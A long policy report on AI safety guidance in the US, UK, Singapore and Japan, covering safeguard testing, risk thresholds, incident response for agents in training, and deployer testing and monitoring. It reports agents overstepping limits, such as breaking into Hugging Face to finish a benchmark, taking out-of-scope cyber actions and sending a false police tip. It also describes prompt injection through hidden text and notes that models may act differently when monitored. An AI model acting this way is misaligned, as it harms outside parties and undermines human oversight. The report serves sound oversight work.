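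These difficulties can bias the estimate in either direction. A red team that is less skilled than the real attackers will make a model look safer than it is. A cheap test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the institute gives the example of early results that suggest a danger which more realistic tests do not confirm. A margin of safety protects the public when the risk is underestimated, but it worsens the effect of an overestimate, because the developer ends up restricting a model that was less dangerous than it seemed.

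Government testers' secret knowledge helps with the sixth difficulty but much less with the fifth, because a government's test can fail to match real conditions just as a company's can.

### The UK's principles for testing safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute has published guidance aimed at the seventh difficulty, titled *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Its five principles form a step-by-step plan for assessing safeguards, and a short template turns the recommendations into specific questions for developers to answer. The institute based both documents on its experience of testing safeguards before and after release, including those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

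The British guidance is much narrower than NIST AI 800-1. It concentrates on whether safeguards work, while the American draft also covers forecasting, theft, monitoring and disclosure. The British guidance is probably easier to use for assessing safeguards, because the American draft spreads its advice on them across several objectives, with separate practices for planning, red teaming and the release decision. The British template puts the questions in one place, and the institute hopes it will standardise how developers carry out these assessments and present them to outsiders. If several companies answered the same questions, a reader could at least see which had left something out.

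A completed template doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this with an example of a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the restaurant example, a red team's failure to get 100 fake reviews past the safeguards would be one piece of evidence. The safety case would also have to explain why a determined restaurant owner would do no better than the red team, which is the weak step in the reasoning that a list of test results can hide.

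The two documents could work well together, with the American draft as the overall plan and the British template covering safeguards. There is less international agreement on safeguard testing than on ordinary capability tests. The Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes safeguard testing, including automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Who should decide how much risk is too much?

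Under the seven objectives, a developer records why it judged the risks to be "within the organization's risk tolerances", but none of the objectives sets a level of risk at which it should refuse to release its model. Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore reach opposite decisions and both be following the guidance.

The UK government's earlier *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was more specific. Published days before the first AI Safety Summit, it collected nine processes that leading developers were using or researchers had proposed. Six matched commitments that companies had made that July, including outside testing, protection of model weights and channels for reporting flaws. The government called the collection a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not policy to be enforced.

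The most demanding item on the menu was "responsible capability scaling". A company would set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold without them. The thresholds would be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The company could set them cautiously low, publish them and tell the government when a model reached one. The government conceded that tests alone would be unlikely to detect every risk reliably, so companies might need to consider other evidence, such as expert forecasts.

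In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold specifies what a model can do and which safeguards it then needs. They argued that comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold should not determine whether a company deploys a model, and they wanted the guidance to include capability thresholds. They also recommended that developers of the most capable models prepare a safety case before release.

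In the restaurant example, a risk threshold might be 1,000 extra fake reviews a year. To apply it, the developer has to guess how many owners will use the model dishonestly, and the marginal risk was 1,000 or 7,600 depending on that guess. A capability threshold might require the developer to add a safeguard that a red team cannot beat in two weeks if more than 21% of the model's fake reviews get past the filter. Anyone with access to the model and the filter could measure that percentage. But it would be the same whether 500 owners or 50,000 misused the model, so a capability threshold can't fully replace an estimate of the risk.

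There are good reasons to leave developers some discretion. Measurement methods are immature, and a fixed number could soon be out of date or give false confidence. Models also differ so much that a uniform limit would either burden many harmless ones or be too loose for the dangerous ones. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had already released at least 180 models large enough to meet the size criterion in the American definition, and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. They wanted developers to apply more extensive practices to the most capable models and lighter ones to the rest.

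Discretion is a problem because the company deciding how much risk to accept also profits from the release, while other people bear most of the harm. If it sets its limit after seeing the test results, it can choose one that its model meets. The objections to a fixed number do not justify waiting, because a company can choose a limit suited to its own model and still write it down before testing, publish it and explain any later change.

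The second draft tells developers to match anticipated capabilities with safeguards in advance, which is close to setting capability thresholds, and to publish relevant details of how they make release decisions. It does not specifically ask them to publish any thresholds they set. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a company kept to its threshold or changed it.

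## What are developers told to do about incidents during training and testing?

Most of NIST AI 800-1 is about people misusing a model. In 2026 the American and British institutes turned to the harm an AI agent can cause by itself while its developer is still training or testing it. A model at that stage has no customers, so terms of service and abuse reports are of little help.

### Why attention moved to the period before release

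Researchers had anticipated that an advanced model can do harm before its public release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways this can happen: staff may misuse the model, outsiders may steal it, or it may take harmful actions on its own. But guidance on incidents mostly dealt with later stages. For example, Japan AISI wrote its incident-response guidance for organisations that deploy and operate AI, especially their senior managers and security teams.

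In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. OpenAI had given them a problem from a benchmark of real software weaknesses and meant to keep them off the internet. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the agents were looking for solutions to problems they had failed to solve, and OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that OpenAI then deliberately slowed its research, including work on its latest model.

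*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. Lebanon24 mentions one developer that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Such incidents are rare per test, but developers run so many tests that they still happen regularly.

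NIST's work on AI incidents began before the breach. The White House had requested it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, as ExecutiveGov notes, and NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026. The breach probably changed the order of work. MeriTalk describes plans to update NIST's general incident-response guidance, but NIST released the separate document on agents in training and evaluation first.

### What counts as an incident

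That document, published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 16 October 2026, introduces the term "SI control incident". "SI" is the new federal term for AI and does not imply that an agent is smarter than people.

According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

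In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's computers. But a control incident need not involve hacking, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission.

Suppose a developer is testing a bookkeeping agent on the accounts of a fictional bakery and has told it to use only the files provided. While looking for a missing invoice, the agent comes across a real flour supplier's password, which a tester left in the files by mistake, and logs in to the supplier's system. This uninstructed breach is a control incident despite the tester's mistake, because the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness caused by human error.

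In a second test, an employee orders the agent to break into the supplier's system, and the agent obeys. This may well be a crime, but it is not a control incident, because the agent was instructed to attack. The definition excludes instructions from both the operator and adversaries, so it doesn't matter whether the employee counts as part of the operator or as an adversary.

In a third case, one of the invoices contains hidden text telling the agent to send the bakery's files to a stranger, and the agent sends them. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so this is not a control incident either. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, had already classed prompt injection as an attack on AI systems, separate from misuse and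 malfunction.

In the last test, the agent finds the supplier's password and prepares to use it, but an engineer notices and stops the run, so this is a near-miss. If the agent had tried the password and failed, it would be less clear whether this was a near-miss, because the agent would not have entered the supplier's system but would have broken the rule about using only the files provided.

### Where "uninstructed" is hard to apply

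Real agents are usually trying to do what a person asked. Axios observed that across dozens of breaches, people set the goal and the agents improvised ways to reach it. Evoke Security's *Rogue Agents* includes comments from two experts who disagreed about the Hugging Face case for this reason. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent did what it was asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, called it rogue because a request to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended.

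The agencies' definition supports Hobbhahn's view. It depends on whether anyone directed the action, and someone can request a goal without directing every step towards it. The definition also covers implicit policies, so it can apply even if the developer never wrote "do not break into other companies". However, an operator with no written policy can decide after an incident what its policy had implied. The agencies partly address this by recommending that operators define each agent's scope of action in advance.

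A reward in training is not an order to attack a particular company, even if OpenAI's training rewarded the behaviour that led to the breach and so arguably taught its agents to do it. Treating a reward as an order would also exclude many incidents caused by a developer's own mistakes, which are the ones developers most need to study.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. If an operator tells an agent to attack a simulated company and it attacks a real one by mistake, the operator never authorised that attack, but the agent did not knowingly cross a boundary. The agencies' example of an agent exploiting human error does not settle the question, because it better fits an agent that discovers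 the error than one that is unaware of it.

Investigators may also not know at first why an agent acted. According to an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, an identity-security company, and summarised by Lebanon24, this makes the exclusion of prompt injection hard to apply. During an incident, responders have an account, its permissions and a record of actions, but no reliable evidence of intent. BeyondTrust has a reason to emphasise accounts, because it sells products for managing them. Still, staff have to stop the agent and save the evidence whether or not they eventually find a hidden instruction, so it makes sense to classify the incident later.

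The Mitiga executive also calls this exclusion a blind spot. NIST's planned update of its general guidance should cover attacks on AI systems, which would narrow the gap. Until then, a developer that prepares only for control incidents will have no plan for attacks like the hidden text in the bakery's invoice.

### The ten practices

The table summarises the organisational duties in the ten voluntary practices, leaving aside the technical design of monitoring and containment.

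| Stage | Practices | Main organisational duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond | Assess the risk before work starts; hold drills; decide how to score severity; give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and protect the monitoring | Define what each agent may do; test whether the monitoring works |
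| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Stop the undesired activity | Set shutdown policies; investigate whether similar agents were involved |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Show that the new controls would have caught the incident; record the decision to restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Warn victims; meet legal reporting duties; publish details where appropriate |

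According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend that an organisation start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. After an incident, the organisation also records the remaining risk and writes a report on what happened. One risk assessment can cover several runs, but a model may gain abilities during training, so an assessment made before the first run could be out of date by the later ones.

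Giving this decision to senior leaders makes it harder to blame a junior engineer afterwards. But the leaders still have no guidance on how much risk is too much, which is also the main gap in NIST AI 800-1. In this case, the people exposed to the risk may be strangers who don't know a test is under way, like the flour supplier.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a month after the federal practices, describes a similar system of approvals. The company says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also says it paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

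### What evidence to keep

AI incidents are hard to reconstruct because a model may behave differently when investigators repeat a test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the problems participants raised at the May workshop. If the incident happened during training, the model may also have changed since.

The agencies therefore recommend that organisations preserve the model's weights, saved versions from earlier in training, the test environment and the logs, as far as an investigation needs them. The logs should be timestamped and hard to tamper with, so that investigators can follow what the agent did and the reasoning it recorded. Organisations should also keep a record of actions that the controls rejected. If the bookkeeping agent tried nine forbidden passwords before one worked, the record of those failures would show that the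 breach was not accidental.

Humans should verify the key facts of an incident. If investigators use AI, they should check its findings with a model from a different family, since a closely related model might share the faults of the one under investigation. On 29 September, more than two weeks before the federal practices, OpenAI proposed tamper-proof records of agents' activity, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's proposals covered only reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards.

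Keeping this much material can conflict with privacy rules and with a company's schedule for deleting data. The law firm writing in the National Law Review advises companies to resolve these conflicts before an incident. It also suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, which can protect the findings from disclosure in court. That is sensible for the company, but it could make companies less willing to share the information that the agencies want at the reporting stage.

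### Whom to notify, and when to bring in auditors

An organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. It should give their response teams a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did, and share lessons with other developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers. In the bakery example, the developer should notify the flour supplier even if the agent had used the supplier's system only to reach its bank.

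The developer must also meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. After that, the agencies ask it to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. In these reports, the developer should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage. Near-misses are useful because they reveal weak controls before anyone is hurt, but outsiders will rarely learn of one unless the developer tells them.

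The Mitiga executive objected that the document neglects victims, none of whom were training or evaluating an agent when they were hit. The objection is only partly fair, because the eighth practice is about victims. But that practice tells developers how to treat them, and a hospital or a bank would need different advice on how to spot and stop somebody else's agent.

His evidence on delays is stronger. He writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The agencies want organisations to inform the public "as early as feasible", in the words of The Vanguard USA, which leaves developers to judge what is feasible. A bill in the US Senate would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. A duty to notify quickly would not have brought the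 Philadelphia tip to light sooner, because Anthropic did not know about it during those 72 days.

At the preparation stage, before any incident, outside auditors and evaluators assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents. The law firm's summary also describes an independent forensic audit as advisable at the reporting stage. That audit establishes why the controls failed, so a firm that did both jobs might have to criticise its own earlier approval.

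### Organisations that evaluate models

The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies say they may also apply to deployers, whose own incident response raises different problems. CISA said the guidance was particularly relevant to unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". Evaluators often work with such agents because they can learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request.

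The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident during a routine cyber evaluation. Scientific American reported that the institute found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 test runs, involving seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In one sequence, an agent tried to get code accepted by the maintainer of a real software project. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

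About 8% of these runs contained an out-of-scope action. This rate is not comparable with the one in 23,500 evaluations mentioned earlier, because the institute was testing cyber abilities and had deliberately given the agents internet access. The agents had not escaped from their test environment, but their actions could still be control incidents under the American definition, because an agent can exceed the scope of its task while using access that its operator gave it.

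When an evaluator tests a developer's model, it may be unclear which of them is the "operator" and whose leaders should accept the risk. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to cover incident notification and vendors' responsibilities in more detail. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner suggests that a contract should also specify who checks the internet connection before a test.

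### The British approach

On 12 October 2026, four days before the American practices came out, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The post sets out the institute's view of the new challenges facing leading developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will help develop those practices. It is broader than the American document, which concentrates on incidents, and reads more like a plan of work than a set of procedures.

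The institute is not a regulator and sets no requirements in the post. It plans to work out the practices with industry and others, as a step towards standards. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that access to unreleased models also helps the institute contribute to emerging international safety standards.

This route is slow, but it is too early to set detailed requirements because developers are still learning which controls work against their newest models. The institute was also revising its own practice. On 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. A developer that needs a training procedure soon will find the American document more useful, because it already divides the work into steps.

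## What are deployers told to test and monitor?

Most of the guidance so far is for organisations that train or evaluate models. A deployer takes a finished model, adds its own parts and gives staff or customers access to the resulting application. The deployer then has to find out whether the whole application does its job safely. The developer could not have tested that, because the application did not exist yet.

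Suppose a bank puts a customer-service assistant on its website to answer questions about fees, cards and loans. For logged-in customers, it can also look up recent transactions and block a lost card. The bank pays a developer for access to the model and builds everything else itself.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

The bank writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages in the bank's documents that are relevant to a question and passes them to the model. It also connects the model to the tool that blocks cards, and adds filters that screen customers' questions and the model's answers.

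Any of these can cause a failure that the developer had no chance to see. An instruction to settle every query in one conversation might encourage the model to guess a fee. If the bank forgets to update a web page, the model will repeat last year's charges. If the model can block cards, a misunderstanding can leave a customer abroad without a working one, rather than just produce a wrong sentence. Users matter too, since some will type half a sentence in a panic and others will be fraudsters.

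The right response depends on the application. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a Singaporean guide to testing applications built on large language models (LLMs), gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for emotional support. A refusal may be appropriate from a travel chatbot but harmful from a mental health one, so someone testing the model alone cannot tell whether the refusal is a failure.

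An application can also be safer than its model, because a filter may catch the model's mistakes. Test results for one therefore don't carry over to the other. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, expects the testing firms in its sandbox programme to be able to distinguish model tests from application tests.

The developer's test results are still useful, and IMDA treats them as evidence of how likely a risk is. The bank should ask its supplier for these results and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model since the tests, because fine-tuning can erode its safeguards. The bank would also be wise to ask how much notice it will get before the model changes and which logs it can see after a problem.

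The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes a format that could hold some of these answers, a "software bill of materials" for AI proposed by the G7's cybersecurity working group. This is a machine-readable list of a system's models, datasets and other components and how they depend on each other. The bank could use it to see what is in the product, but not how the product behaves in use.

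### What the UK institute offers buyers

Raconteur, a business publication, argued that UK AISI's tests would not spare a British bank any of this work. It wrote that the institute does not assess how a model affects particular organisations or industries, and gives no guidance on deploying one safely.

This is largely right. UK AISI tests models, and its guidance on safeguards and frontier development is written for the companies that build them. But Raconteur also wrote, without citing a source, that the institute can give models a "trusted vendor" stamp. The institute does not certify models. The article also concluded that deployers are liable for anything that goes wrong. That doesn't follow from a lack of guidance, because liability depends on the law and on what the bank and its supplier agreed.

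The help buyers get is mostly indirect. If UK AISI finds a flaw before release and the developer fixes it, every buyer benefits. The bank's engineers can also run Inspect, the institute's free testing platform, on their own assistant.

Other British bodies address deployers' concerns more directly. The Information Commissioner's Office publishes guidance on AI and data protection, and the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 guidelines on secure AI development include advice on deployment and operation. Both deal mainly with personal data and security, so the bank still needs a way to test things like whether the assistant states the bank's fees correctly.

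### Choosing the tests

The Starter Kit is more practical. It comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, not the country's safety institute. The Kit is voluntary and concentrates on testing before launch. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes an earlier version with four risks. Version 1.0, released in January 2026 after more than 60 companies commented, adds bias in decision making.

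The middle column of this table applies the five risks to the bank.

| Risk | How the bank's assistant could fail | How to test the whole application |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It invents a fee | Compare its answers with correct ones; ask off-topic questions that it should decline |
| Bias in decision making | It suggests different loans to equally qualified customers | Compare outcomes across groups; change one detail, such as gender, and see whether the answer changes |
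| Undesirable content | It gives harmful advice to someone in distress | Ask a mix of harmless, ambiguous and malicious questions |
| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's balance | Ask for specific records that it can reach |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It obeys a fraudster's instructions | Attack it directly, and hide instructions in material that it reads |

Few organisations can test all of these risks thoroughly. IMDA suggests listing the application's common uses, checking which risks apply to each, and judging which are serious enough to matter. Its example is a medical chatbot for hospital staff, where wrong or biased advice is the main concern and data leakage may matter less because outsiders can't use it. This understates the leakage risk a little, since an employee may look up records they have no right to see. IMDA does recommend a small test even for risks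 that seem minor.

For the bank, data leakage is a high-priority risk. The assistant is open to the public, connects to other systems, and has some vulnerable users. It also produces far more answers than staff could check one by one. Bias matters much more if the assistant recommends loans than if it only explains them.

The Kit focuses on applications that generate text, so it does not fully cover the bank's system, which also has a card-blocking tool. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a separate Singaporean framework for deploying AI agents, updated with real-world case studies in May 2026.

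The bank can take some questions from public benchmarks. IMDA recommends several for harmful content, although its own Singaporean question sets were still in development in January 2026. It recommends none for data leakage or biased decisions, because those risks depend too much on the application. The bank will have to write its own questions for them, with help from people who know its products.

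IMDA advises testing with at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It also recommends red teaming, because a fixed list of questions can't cover every attack or adapt to a long conversation. Red teamers can play attackers or confused customers, who are more common.

The Kit understates how many questions are needed to detect rare failures. According to a footnote, about 10,000 questions would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If each question has an independent 0.01% chance of failing, 10,000 questions have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 questions. For a rare but serious failure, such as revealing a stranger's account, the bank would do better to restrict what the assistant can access than to keep adding questions.

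### Scoring the answers

Some answers are easy to mark. If the assistant should reply to off-topic questions with a fixed sentence, a simple program can check for it. Longer answers are harder, because two correct replies may share few words. IMDA suggests dividing each answer into separate claims and calculating two scores:

- precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

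Suppose a customer loses a card abroad, and the bank's experts decide that a full reply contains five facts. The assistant makes four claims, and three match the experts' list. Its precision is 75% (three of four claims) and its completeness is 60% (three of five facts).

IMDA notes that a question-answering application may put precision first, because users can ask for more information. This works for a question about opening hours, but a customer who asks about a lost card and isn't told that thieves can still use it won't know to ask about that risk.

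Another language model can mark the answers, which is quick and works even when answers are paraphrased. But it may give the same answer different marks on different days, or favour longer answers. IMDA therefore wants human experts to check a sample, and to do more of the marking when the stakes are high.

If the score is poor, the bank needs to know which part failed. IMDA compares RAG to an open-book exam, in which a student may find the wrong chapter or may find the right one and misread it. The bank can test for these two failures separately by checking which passages the software retrieved, then whether they support the answer. This is useful even when the answers are correct, because the model might have been right by luck. But an answer that matches an outdated fees page will score perfectly for support and still be wrong, so somebody has to check the pages too.

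To test for data leakage, the bank should mostly ask for particular records that the assistant can reach. It can also plant an invented marker, called a canary phrase, in a test document and check whether it appears in an answer. The bank should record attempted leaks as well as successful ones. For example, it should count a case where the assistant agrees to supply a stranger's address but gets it wrong, because the address stayed private only by luck.

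The tests should also include legitimate requests, such as a customer asking to see her own balance, because an assistant that refuses every request would pass a test for leaks but be useless.

The Kit shows how a stricter system prompt can make a model refuse to share a client's address. But IMDA reports that security projects advise against relying on system prompts as critical controls. The bank's account software should withhold other customers' records even if the model requests them, and the tests can confirm that it does.

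Bias is harder to score because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 200 men and 200 women ask about a loan, and 100 of the men and 40 of the women qualify. An assistant that recommends the loan to everyone who qualifies, and to nobody else, treats qualified men and women identically. Yet it recommends the loan to 50% of the men and 20% of the women. The women's rate is 40% of the men's, and under an American rule of thumb for hiring, anything below 80% signals possible bias.

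IMDA acknowledges that no application can satisfy every measure at once, so the bank has to decide which one matters most. It also has to ask whether its rules for who qualifies are fair, because a test that uses those rules as its standard cannot reveal a problem with them.

### Setting a pass mark and acting on the result

IMDA lets each organisation choose its own pass mark but recommends setting it before testing. For illegal content or severe harm, the pass mark should be zero failures on the known test questions. The bank could reasonably apply the same standard to disclosing another customer's data.

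For ordinary errors, IMDA suggests comparing the application with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job. If call-centre staff answer 94% of a set of questions correctly, the bank might expect the assistant to do at least as well. The assistant could still pose a greater risk at the same score, because it may give the same wrong answer to everyone, while one employee's mistake about a fee reaches only that employee's customers.

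Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 test questions and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. GovTech, the government technology agency that developed Litmus, accepts this because most users are not skilled attackers. However, it requires an investigation of any failure on high-stakes topics, which a good average could otherwise hide.

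A single grade has the same weakness. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how to run the Kit's tests with a free tool, Moonshot, which converts the final score into a grade from A to E. The user chooses how many questions to run, so one company's A may be based on far more evidence than another's. The bank should read the failed answers before trusting the grade.

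After the tests, an organisation may raise its pass mark. It may also lower it if it can justify doing so, but meeting a launch date is not a justification. For example, the bank might accept more errors in draft replies if it decides that staff will approve each reply before sending it.

If the assistant fails, IMDA recommends examining its parts. Suppose a harmful answer got past the output filter. The filter may have missed the problem, and the bank needs a better filter or an additional one. Or it may have given the answer a high risk score just below the level for blocking. The bank could lower that level, but the filter would also block more harmless answers. Changing filters and instructions is usually cheaper than retraining the model, so it makes sense to try those changes first and repeat the tests after each one.

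Some weaknesses will remain, and the bank can warn users about them. The team behind GPT-Legal, which summarises Singaporean court judgments, combined automatic scores with human review. It then made the application highlight paragraphs that had weak support in the original judgment, so lawyers would know what to check.

### What happened in Singapore's Assurance Pilot

Much of this advice came from practical trials. Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* (2025) reports that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. More than 30 companies tested real applications, and MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025) reports that the results came out that May. In each of the four cases IMDA describes in the Kit, a specialist firm tested another organisation's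 application.

The case closest to the bank's involved Tookitaki, whose software summarises alerts about possible money laundering. The testing firm Resaro used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values. It extracted facts from each summary, compared them with the correct ones and calculated precision, the share of extracted facts that were right. Precision falls when a summary invents a payment, but a summary that omits the suspicious payment can still score perfectly, so a bank would also want a completeness score.

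AIDX tested a public health chatbot for Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts. It also used an AI agent to test the chatbot further over several turns of conversation. The testers found that artificial prompts had to be combined with realistic user behaviour, and that safety thresholds needed input from medical experts.

Prism Eval tested a customer-service chatbot at Changi Airport with software that attacked it, judged each reply and refined the next attack. Asenion tested Mind Interview, which scores job candidates, by creating candidates who gave identical answers but differed in race and gender, so any gap in their scores had to come from race or gender. The bank could use the same method to test loan recommendations.

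IMDA's summaries of the four cases contain methods and lessons but no failure rates. They are good evidence that companies can run such tests on working products and that the tests have to fit the product. They don't show how safe the products were or whether this kind of testing reduced harm after launch.

### Monitoring after launch

Deployers need to monitor a system even after testing it, because customers will ask things that no tester thought of and the supplier may update the model. But there is much less guidance on monitoring than on testing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by NIST as AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the problems but don't try to tell anyone what to do. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. The document gives total attendance as over 250, but its counts for the three workshops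 add up to 216.

They divided monitoring into six categories. The middle column again applies them to the bank.

| Category | What the bank would watch | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about fees are still correct | Live conversations come without an answer key, and gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available | Logs sit in separate systems |
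| Human factors | Whether customers understand the assistant or trust it too much | Researchers know little about users' intentions, and surveys tend to reach the unhappy |
| Security | Whether anyone is extracting data | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether it follows banking and privacy rules | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups get worse service | Harm spread thinly across many people may not appear in individual reports |

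Workshop participants also complained that they lack trusted standards for choosing methods. Monitoring costs money, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little incentive to report incidents. Information is unevenly spread along the supply chain.

This evidence consists of opinions and published literature, so it can't show how common each problem is, but it may show gaps in research. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have studied them too little.

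The workshops left basic questions open, including who should monitor, how often, and who can act on the findings. The bank can't wait for a consensus, so it could rerun its original test questions whenever it or the supplier changes something, which would catch changes in known answers. Staff could also check a random sample of conversations every week, which might reveal questions nobody had expected. To protect customers' privacy, the bank should remove identifying details where it can and limit who sees the rest.

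### When to stop the assistant

Japan's institute has a guide to red teaming, but its *Approach Book* assumes that incidents will happen despite such testing. It presents the concept of an AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), which extends ordinary cybersecurity response. An organisation assesses its AI system for observability, which is how well staff can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability, which is how precisely they can limit the damage.

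Ideally, staff can both observe and control a system. If they can only observe it, they can watch a fault spread but can't intervene. They may have to shut down everything if they can control the system but not observe it, because they won't know what is wrong.

Suppose a document containing customers' personal details gets into the collection that the bank's assistant searches. If the bank logs which passages the assistant retrieved for each answer, it can find the document and remove it while the rest of the service continues. Without those logs, it can't tell whether the details came from a document, an outside service or the model itself, and would have to switch the assistant off.

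Agents need the same treatment, but they make longer chains of decisions. In one of the AI Safety Institute's hypothetical scenarios, hidden text in a report causes a company's planning agent to ship goods in the middle of the night. The developer says its model is working normally, the provider says the command was unexpected, and nobody can find the cause. In the better version, monitoring software detects the command and blocks the shipment while other work continues. The bank could similarly cut off the card-blocking tool and let the assistant keep answering questions.

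AI-IRS is still a concept, and the scenarios illustrate it but don't test it. The institute expects to produce implementation guides later. The most ambitious and most doubtful idea in AI-IRS is that AI would work out what caused an incident, contain it and improve its own responses over time. In another scenario, the AI finds mislabelled training data and restores a model before any person intervenes. Speed is valuable when an agent is acting, but an automatic responder can also misjudge the cause. After the first emergency step, it is safer to follow the American agencies' advice on control incidents, which is that humans should verify the key facts.

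The bank can turn this into rules before launch. If staff know which part is at fault and can isolate it, they stop that part. For example, they withdraw the page behind a wrong fee or disconnect the tool that wrongly blocked a card. If the assistant reveals one customer's data to another and staff can't quickly find out how, they stop the whole service, even after one case. If a routine retest falls below the pass mark after a supplier's update, the bank goes back to the previous version if the supplier still offers it. Someone on duty at night and at weekends needs the authority to take these steps without waiting for a meeting, and customers need a phone number that still works when the assistant is off.

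## How should a third-party evaluator run and report a test?

A buyer who wants an independent view of a model can hire a third-party evaluator. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for these evaluators, *Best Practice*. It covers the steps of an evaluation in order: setting an objective, defining what to measure, choosing a test, writing a protocol, running the test and fixing what goes wrong.

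The guidance covers automated evaluations. In these tests, software asks a model questions, and a program, often another language model, grades the answers. The Network expects these to be among the first tests new evaluators run. It also assumes that evaluators will use a benchmark, an existing set of test questions, rather than write their own.

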